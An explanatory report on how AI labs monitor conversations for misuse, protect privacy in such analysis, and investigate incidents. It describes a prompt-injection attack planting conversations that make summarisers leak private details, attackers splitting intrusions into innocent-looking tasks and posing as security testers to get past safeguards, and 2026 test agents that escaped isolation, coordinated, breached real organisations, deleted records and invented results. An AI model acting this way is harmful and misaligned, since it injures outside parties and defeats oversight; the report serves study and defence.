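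Tamkin and colleagues used the same method to check the classifiers that flag misuse. They had Claude score each of 500,000 conversations for concern from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreements helped the researchers find false alarms. Where the classifiers had flagged many conversations that Claude found harmless, the researchers found people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does.

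The researchers looked for content that Claude found concerning but the classifiers had missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

The researchers treated Claude's score as the truth, which weakens this check. The score had agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84), but if Claude and the classifiers both misread a harmful conversation, the error will look like agreement. The 0.71 also comes from comparing averages over whole clusters, so a lab can't use it to work out what share of individual harmful conversations its classifiers catch.

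### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026 Anthropic began letting three outside groups design their own studies with the tool. It chose groups it already knew and trusted to tolerate the problems of a pilot. The samples came from April and May and included only users on consumer plans. METR's sample consisted of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who had agreed to let the company train on their data. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

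| Partner | Subject | Sample | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab | How people divide work with Claude | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab | How people feel while using Claude | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
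| METR | How much time coding agents save | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Each partner wrote its own facets, tested them on WildChat and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final facets, and the company ran them on Claude conversations at its own expense. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before giving the partners the descriptions and counts. They shared most of the clusters that described misuse but withheld those that described how users had got round the safeguards, and gave the partner a reason each time. This is a sensible precaution, but the public data therefore lack the information that would most help an outsider judge how well the safeguards work.

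The partners had about 60 days to analyse the results and write them up. Anthropic then reviewed the drafts under its limited right to object, and asked for corrections only to how the partners had described the tool. It has published the exact outputs the partners received.

Anthropic (2026) announced the early findings in August. The Stanford researchers found that more than half of conversations involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common, but it often helped people clarify what they wanted.

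The Oxford group found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Their absorption, frustration and enjoyment followed patterns much like those in a separate study of everyday internet browsing. METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with the actual times. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Neither group had finished its write-up as of August.

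These findings depend on Claude's reading of the conversations. Anthropic warns that its 2024 accuracy figures came from questions about topics, and that it did not validate questions about users' emotions or the model's behaviour. This matters most for Oxford's study, in which Claude judged both how warm the assistant was and how happy the user seemed from the same text. Some of the link between the two may therefore come from how Claude reads friendly exchanges.

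The pilot took about six months, which Anthropic calls slow by a lab's standards, and it used a lot of staff time. Anthropic's own researchers reword their questions many times over several weeks. The partners could not do this on Claude data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect substitute. Its conversations are more casual and creative than Claude's usual traffic, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations.

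### Questions that force an answer

When a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude always gives one, even if the conversation offers no basis for it. Anthropic gives the invented example of a facet about the user's attitude to running. If a user asks for book recommendations, Claude might answer that the user dislikes running, because reading suggests they prefer sitting still.

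In a study of harm, a question that assumes a mistake can produce alarming numbers. Suppose that Claude made a real mistake in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and a researcher has the tool answer "What did the assistant do wrong in this conversation?" for each one. The tool will return 1,000 mistakes. It might sort 300 of them into a cluster titled "overconfident answers", and a reader who sees only the title and the count can't tell that most of these were correct answers given without hedging.

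A better question would be, "Did the assistant do anything that could have harmed the user? Answer yes, no or unclear." The researcher can then ask for a description of the problem only in the "yes" cases. Anthropic recommends either including an option such as "nothing notable" or first selecting the conversations with a separate classifier. The count will still contain errors, but the wording of the question will no longer cause every conversation to be included.

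Cluster titles can exaggerate despite careful wording, because Anthropic instructs the model that writes them to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps safety staff who would rather see too much than too little, but it makes titles harsher than the typical conversation deserves. For example, ordinary guidance on a legal question can end up titled "uncredentialed legal advice".

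The counts are also unstable, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a small change in how Claude phrases its answers can split one topic into several. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Anthropic advises researchers not to use these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

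### Whether the summaries can leak

Before publishing the pilot data, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available, to try to identify a user or otherwise break Anthropic's privacy standard. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

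The Imperial team worked on finished clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper accepted at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, studied an attacker who interferes earlier, by planting conversations that the tool will analyse. They resemble the victim's conversation, so the tool is likely to group them with it, and they contain instructions meant to make the models repeat the victim's private details in the summary.

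The researchers built a local copy of the system from the published description and did not attack Anthropic's servers. They filled the copy with 1,000 WildChat conversations and added artificial medical chats as targets, one at a time. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. An attacker who guessed from those facts alone was right 22% of the time.

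When the copy ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack named a disease in 65% of cases, and the disease it named was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the tool's instructions, it named a disease in 17% of cases and was right every time it did. The attack became much harder with more data. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version succeeded for two of the 100 targeted chats.

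The result that should worry Anthropic most is that the auditing model rejected none of the 163 summaries from which Annamalai and colleagues had correctly extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its reasoning was that the summaries contained no names or addresses and that age and sex are common facts, but age and sex together with a symptom were enough to pick out the target.

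Anthropic thinks outsiders could plant conversations in a study's sample, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider would not know what question the researchers were asking or when to plant the conversations, because Anthropic publishes a sample's dates only after the study. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic, end up in the same cluster and get past both automated and human review.

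Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this defence. Anthropic considered an outsider who plants conversations and, separately, a dishonest researcher who designs a malicious study. It did not consider a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knows a study's design and also plants conversations. Citing Anthropic's reports of misuse, they add that attackers may well be able to insert millions of conversations. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

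Sampling protects users better than this reply suggests. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 250 million (an invented total). The victim's conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, and the attacker can't improve those odds by planting more of their own. An attack on a chosen victim therefore looks unlikely to succeed. Annamalai and colleagues always put the target in the data, so their success rates don't account for sampling. But the protection weakens if a lab analyses most of its traffic, or if the victim has discussed the same illness in hundreds of conversations.

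The audit and the attack are therefore compatible. Imperial showed that a capable outsider could not identify users from this set of finished clusters, while Annamalai and colleagues showed that a deliberate attack can defeat all the tool's layers of protection at once. Neither tested planting against the live system. Kairouz, who works at Google, also helped to design Urania, the main alternative to Anthropic's approach.

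### Privacy by adding noise

Anthropic's tool depends on models following their instructions to leave private details out. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replaced that reliance with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. Urania applies the limit to single conversations. Imagine running an analysis twice, once with a particular conversation in the data and once without it. For every set of results E that the analysis could produce, the limit requires that

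Pr[E with the conversation] ≤ e^ε × Pr[E without it] + δ

and that the same holds with the two cases swapped. Epsilon (ε) controls how far apart the two probabilities may be, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, often zero or close to it. At an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the conversation can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

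A tool meets this limit by adding random noise to what it publishes. For a simple count, Urania adds a random whole number x to the true figure, drawn with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). If one conversation can change the count by at most one, the standard deviation of this noise is about √2 ÷ ε. When ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, and the noise is between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time.

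If 5,000 conversations are about tax returns, the published count will usually be between 4,970 and 5,030, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If three conversations are about culturing a dangerous virus, the published count will usually be between −27 and 33, and readers couldn't tell from it whether the true number was zero, three or twenty.

Urania follows the outline of Clio but adds noise when it places the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary, so an instruction hidden in a planted conversation never reaches that model.

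This protection removes a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues ran a simplified Clio without the guarantee on the same public chats and measured what share of its topics Urania also found. At the loosest setting, with an epsilon of 10 for the clustering and 5 for the keywords, Urania covered 72% of the topics. At the strictest, with epsilons of 2 and 1, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting is much looser than the 0.1 in the calculation above. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation. A safety team would need to know which kinds, but the researchers could not determine this.

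AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but on average rated both kinds below 1.4 out of 5.

The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, but most people have more than one. If a user has 100 conversations about the same illness, the limit for all of them together is 100 times epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.1 per conversation, the total is 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, a limit so loose that it gives almost no protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

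Google has since used Urania on its customers' data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation…*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people made or edited images. They kept the total epsilon at or below 0.04 and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Random sampling helps keep epsilon this low because nobody can be sure that a given conversation was in the sample.

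Tucker-Ray and colleagues still obtained about 800 clusters, on subjects from floor plans to fake football broadcasts. Nearly 80% of the conversations in the social and viral clusters asked for pictures with people in them, and users named Rembrandt more often than any other artist. The noise has little effect on patterns this common, but they could not compare the categories precisely on measures such as how many words people used.

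Counting combinations of attributes is harder still. According to *SHIP* (2026), which compares methods with strict guarantees, most earlier work publishes each attribute separately. A lab might learn how many conversations concern pesticides and how many come from new accounts, but not how many conversations about pesticides come from new accounts, which is the figure an investigator would want.

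Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. At an epsilon of 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attack extracted were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At an epsilon of 50, the figure rose to 65% with the Claude models and 100% with Qwen. Both values are far too high for real use. Urania should resist the attack better at the settings Google used, but the researchers did not test those.

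### Fixed categories at OpenAI

OpenAI's usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), sorted chats using fixed lists of labels instead of free-text summaries. As Annamalai and colleagues describe the method, a tool called Privacy Filter first removes personal details from the chats. Five classifiers, each a language model with up to 333 labels to choose from, then label the chats, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine 100 users.

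A fixed list of labels can leak little private information, because a label such as "health advice" cannot contain somebody's diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues still see two theoretical weaknesses, though they have not tried to exploit either. A rare combination of labels could point to one person, and an attacker with many accounts could push a small group over the threshold of 100.

Fixed labels also suit counting, since a lab can apply the same list every month and see what has changed. But the lab will only find what somebody has put on the list. The spam network that Clio exposed would probably have gone unnoticed under a label such as "marketing" or "writing". Anthropic therefore recommends using both methods, with fixed categories to measure how common something is and open clusters to learn what each category contains.

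### Why a single grave case disappears

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. A sample could miss such a case entirely. Each study in the pilot used a sample of 250,000 conversations. If two conversations in every million involved serious work on a weapon, a sample of that size would contain half a case on average, and about 60% of such samples would contain none.

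Even a larger sample may miss rare cases. If the tool deletes clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, a lab would need to analyse about 25 million conversations to expect 50 such cases, and all 50 would have to land in the same cluster. A lab could afford the analysis, which would cost roughly $12,000 at Anthropic's 2024 prices, but conversations from 50 people working on different weapons in different languages would probably not form a cluster.

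The version for safety staff has no minimum cluster size, but k-means still assigns every conversation to a cluster. A request about a nerve agent may end up among 99 questions about chemistry homework. The model that writes the cluster's title reads only a sample of the conversations and will most likely choose something like "Help with chemistry problems". If the dangerous conversation has a concern score of 5 and the others score 1, the cluster's average is 1.04.

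A lab that uses differential privacy deliberately gives up learning from single cases, because the method guarantees that adding one conversation won't noticeably change a published result. OpenAI's threshold of 100 users has much the same effect.

The same tools are good at detecting misuse that many accounts carry out in a similar way, and they caught both the spam network and the resellers. To catch the person asking about the nerve agent, a lab has to check each conversation's score, and someone must have permission to read the highest-scoring ones.

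## Finding and investigating rare, serious misuse

When a lab checks every conversation for rare, serious misuse, nearly all the conversations it flags will be innocent. OpenAI and Anthropic follow similar steps. Software screens the traffic, slower and more expensive checks discard most of the flags, and people read what is left. If they find serious misuse, they look for other accounts run by the same person or group, close them, and use the case to improve the screening. Some of Anthropic's investigations start instead with leads from intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page.

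### Why one check is not enough

Anthropic runs several classifiers on Claude.ai at once, each a Claude model that looks for one kind of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). To find images of child sexual abuse, it also compares a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each uploaded picture with databases of known images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and a classifier for images not in any database accounted for 2,018.

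No such database could exist for weapons work, because people can word a request in endless ways. The lab has to rely on classifiers, and when the misuse is very rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a lab handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 involve grave misuse. Its screen has a recall of 90%, so it flags nine of the ten. It also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one innocent conversation in every thousand. That comes to about 100,000 false flags. If p is the share of conversations that are grave, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

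precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

With these figures the precision is about 0.009%, or one real case in roughly 11,000 flags. The lab therefore runs a second check, perhaps with a larger model, on only the flagged conversations. This check can cost a thousand times as much per conversation as the screen and still cost no more than the screen in total. If it has the same error rates as the screen, and the two make errors independently, few enough conversations remain flagged for people to read them.

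| Stage | Grave conversations | Innocent conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 99,999,990 | 0.00001% |
| After the screen | 9 | about 100,000 | 0.009% |
| After the second check | about 8 | about 100 | about 7.5% |

Independence is hard to achieve. Two language models trained on similar text will probably both wrongly flag the same toxicology student. If the second check wrongly confirms 10% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, about 10,000 innocent conversations remain instead of about 100. Correlation does less damage to the real cases, since the second check will probably also catch the obviously grave conversations that the screen caught. But the tenth case, which the screen missed, never reaches the second check.

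*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recommends several layers of safeguards because each one is flawed, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. When the layers' errors correlate, misuse that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. Attackers also look for flaws by rewording a request until it gets past the classifiers, so a lab can't assume that its recall on test examples will hold against them. The second check helps most when it uses evidence that the screen didn't use, such as the rest of the account's activity.

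Human review takes time and exposes innocent people's conversations to strangers. A reviewer who reads everything flagged by two independent checks will see about 100 innocent people's conversations, or about 12 for each real case. At five minutes each, the work takes nine hours. With the correlated errors, it takes more than 800 hours, and the reviewer reads 10,000 innocent conversations. A reviewer who can't decide from one conversation will also want to see the user's others. If each of the 100 innocent users has 200 conversations, staff could end up opening 20,000, and asking a colleague for a second opinion exposes the same people again.

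### Summarising a whole account

When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, its staff expected some kinds of misuse that they could not name in advance, and some harm that no single request would reveal. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm that cheats advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how they dealt with both problems.

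A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the original can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language. Sumers and colleagues don't publish the summariser's exact instructions, to make it harder for attackers to write text that misleads it.

A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report breaks the usage down by type, analyses possible harms and cites the interactions that best represent them. The model also assigns the account to a harm tier, using a list of definitions and examples, and staff use the tiers to decide which accounts to review. The model is instructed to flag plainly harmful use even if it isn't on the list, and it has done so at least once, for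 attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

Reviewers read the account report first. If they agree that it points to a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The citations let them check the model's claims without reading everything, and the random sample shows whether the model picked out a few bad interactions from an otherwise ordinary account. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text.

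Staff who compared the interaction summaries with the originals rated 96% accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Those figures include summaries with minor faults. At 96% accuracy, an account with 300 summaries would have about 12 that were not accurate enough. Sumers and colleagues write only that the account reports were "highly reliable". They measured precision and recall against the reviewers' decisions but published neither number. If the reviewers saw only accounts that the system put forward, the recall figure would leave out the accounts it missed.

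Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Models were much less capable then. The method also depends on stored records, so it can't cover customers with zero data retention.

### What text reveals about intent

Individual requests in a harmful operation are often routine. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that posted criticism of the United States under invented identities. They used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for spreadsheets, all common office tasks. But they also asked it to polish work reports about the operation, and those reports made the purpose of the spreadsheets much clearer. The fraud networks in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) also used ChatGPT partly for translation, another routine task.

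Sometimes reviewing a whole account still leaves the user's intent unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the scientists but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. In one case Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application that either a vaccine researcher or an attacker could have submitted. The application was for research on altering the chikungunya virus, and Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus, as WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports.

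Anthropic therefore acted on what the work could make possible, without determining what the scientists intended. This is probably the right rule for the most serious harms, but it means that labs will ban some people who have done nothing wrong.

A person can also have both honest and criminal aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting. If a reviewer had asked him for proof of authorised security work, he might have been able to provide it.

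OpenAI has a similar difficulty with threats of violence. It sends conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others to a small trained team that can ban accounts, as it explained in *Helping people when they need it most*. A limited number of cases then get a further review with more context and expertise, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard cases. OpenAI keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date.

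After this kind of review, OpenAI in June 2025 banned the account of a person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI told a Canadian minister that its automated system had detected the account and that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", so it did not alert the police. The reviewers had to compare the account with others containing violent text, without the hindsight that now makes it look like an obvious warning. OpenAI has not published how many such accounts there were or how many were not followed by violence.

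### Linking accounts

Once reviewers have confirmed serious misuse, they look for other accounts behind it. They can compare payment details, log-in times, network addresses and distinctive prompts. Companies trying to copy Claude by training their own models on its answers have spread the work across many accounts, and a single exchange would look much like any other customer's question. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*, between May and July 2026 Anthropic counted more than 151 million such exchanges from over 3,500 accounts that it judged fraudulent, or about 43,000 per account.

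Investigators also look outside their own records. In its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI checked one user's statements to ChatGPT about harassing dissidents against public online activity, and found activity consistent with some of the tactics he described. Such checks are useful because what people tell chatbots about their operations may be exaggerated or partly made up.

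Investigators can link misuse to the wrong person, because thousands of students may share one university network address and a stolen account leads back to its owner. Anthropic found that one attacker had spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an API key stolen from a company. Closing the company's account would cut off both the attacker and the company.

In November 2025 several creators lost their YouTube channels after YouTube linked them to a banned channel that they said they had nothing to do with, according to NDTV Profit's *YouTube Bans Multiple Channels Over ‘Link To Unknown Accounts’, Says Report* (2025). VidIQ, a company that makes tools for creators, said YouTube restored the channels only after their owners drew enough attention online. Because such links can be wrong, a lab should treat a link as a reason to examine the second account, and close that account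 only if it finds separate evidence of misuse there.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, which it described on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

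The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, each legitimate-looking by itself, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. They also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences. In the full report, Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, which suggests that volume and persistence exposed the group more than any single request did. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the safeguards missed it.

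Anthropic then investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

From the requests, answers and timing in the records, Anthropic inferred that AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At the peak Claude handled thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human team could type. That speed is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but weaker evidence about who was making the decisions, because an ordinary script can work just as fast.

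Anthropic also doesn't say what unit it used to measure the work. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did about 1% to 14% of the work in these examples, compared with Anthropic's overall estimate of 10% to 20%. The examples broadly support the claim that people did little of the work, but the overall estimate is less exact than it looks.

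The public summary initially misstated the speed as thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.

Claude's account of events was also unreliable. It sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so an investigator can't treat a log entry reporting a successful break-in as proof of one. Anthropic says it validated a handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how.

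Outside security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. But the attack didn't require a model to perform unusually well, since the attackers mostly used common open-source tools and Claude made frequent mistakes. Others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their own networks for the same attacker. This complaint is harder to answer, because the full report contains no indicators and doesn't give the grounds for attributing the campaign to China. Anthropic also suggested that other companies' models probably show the same pattern, but this is a guess, since it can see only how Claude is used.

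After the case, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. In September 2026, it reported that every class of attacker it had investigated now worked the way GTG-1002 had. That report did include indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage case.

### Turning cases into better safeguards

Because single cases can mislead, Anthropic also studied 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that the ability to orchestrate an attack now separated high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill did. Anthropic then updated the classifiers that look for the most dangerous attackers and extended its probes, which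 monitor a model's internal activity for warning signs, to cover the behaviour it had found.

The 832 accounts were only some of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in that period, chosen because it had enough detail to assess their techniques. Attackers caught at the first request left little detail, and those who were never caught are missing altogether. Classifiers tuned on this group may therefore become better at catching people who resemble those already caught.

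Tests can correct some of this bias. Staff can write artificial cases based on a real one, varying the wording and the number of accounts, then run them through the whole procedure, including human review, and measure how many it catches. The lab can keep using these cases after it has had to delete the user's text.

### How failure shows

A flag is useful only once somebody reads it, and Anthropic's test transcripts went unread for months. A lab can monitor this fairly easily by recording how old its unread flags are and how many are deleted under its deletion rules before anyone opens them.

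Managers can hide a shortage of reviewers by raising the score a conversation needs to be flagged. Suppose a team can read 500 flagged conversations a month and the classifier flags 2,000. The lab can hire more reviewers, let the queue grow, or raise the threshold. If it keeps raising the threshold so that only 500 are flagged each month, the team will appear to keep up, but the monthly count will stay near 500 even if misuse doubles, because it now measures the size of the team. The lab should keep counting the conversations just below the threshold and read a small sample of them, even though this further reduces users' privacy.

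Wrongful bans are easier to trace. The figures below come from Anthropic's updates from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
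| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold compared with the previous six months. Innocent users clearly fared worse, though the table doesn't give the error rate. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. The rest may include spammers who opened new accounts and innocent people who gave up. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.37% of all bans, but the true share of mistakes is probably higher.

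The totals are even less useful for measuring serious misuse. Since January 2026 the updates have included bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude in an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason. Such cases may be very common. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, citing the newspaper Vedomosti's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries brought in 5% to 7% of revenue from January to September 2026. Anthropic explained that it keeps receiving money from such users until it finds and blocks them.

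Human review doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic closed more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine fintech firm. Its notice said automated systems had found many signals of a violation and staff had reviewed them to confirm the finding. The company later restored access, and Belo's technology chief called the ban a false positive, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. He also said Anthropic never told the firm which rule it had broken, which makes an appeal hard to write. Reviewers who see only the signals that led to a flag may be inclined to agree with it. Labs could test for this by mixing ordinary accounts into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers ban.

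Appealing can also mean giving up some privacy. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic has been able to ask users whose accounts it has flagged for possible fraud to verify their identity with a government document or an image of their face, according to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*. If a classifier flags a user by mistake, that user may have to give the lab more personal data than a user it never flagged.

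Even a correct ban may only move the misuse elsewhere. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's February 2026 update added that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A fall in detected misuse at one lab can therefore mean that the safeguards worked, that the attackers left, or that they learned to avoid detection.

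Other labs could help tell these apart. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the four companies were using the agreement. The institute found regular reports on misuse from OpenAI and Anthropic, one relevant report from Google, and none about frontier models from Meta or xAI.

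## Investigating incidents caused by AI agents

An AI agent can also cause an incident without anyone misusing it, by breaking a limit while doing a legitimate task. The lab then has no account to ban and no user's intentions to work out. Its main evidence is the agent's action log and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out between actions. Many of these logs come from the lab's own tests and training, so customer contracts don't limit who may read them. The injured party may be an outsider who hasn't noticed the harm, or who knows of an attack but not who carried it out.

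The lab has to detect the event, contain it, preserve the logs, reconstruct what happened, find the cause, search older logs for similar events, notify the people affected and revise its threat model. The order is approximate. For example, if an outsider's passwords turn up in an agent's log, the lab needs to tell that person long before it finds the cause.

### The cases of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and on a more persistent research model that only a few staff used. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an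 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, where they took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed breaches of three organisations. All three happened in tests involving Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI labs. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third company's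 application and stopped when it concluded the target was real.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed it in January, during a test built by the same evaluator. Anthropic also said that in the Opus 4.7 case, the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had mentioned access to a database but no deletion. Google and Meta have reportedly had test incidents at Irregular too.

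On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated blocks, entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service and wrote files to an internal server there, according to AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI reportedly learned of the event in August and told the government on 10 September.

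The table counts days from the first known unauthorised access in each case. It gives a range where only the month is known, and "unknown" where the sources give no date.

| Case | Event date | Who noticed | Time until the lab detected it | Time until the victim was notified | Time until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | 9 days | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
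| Earliest of three breaches (Anthropic) | April | Anthropic | 85–114 days | 88–117 days, if the lab could reach the victim | 91–120 days |
| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | Anthropic | 6–8 months | Unknown | 7–8 months |
| Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | 18 June | Reportedly OpenAI | 44–74 days | 84 days | Unknown |
| Google test at Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
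| Meta test at Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

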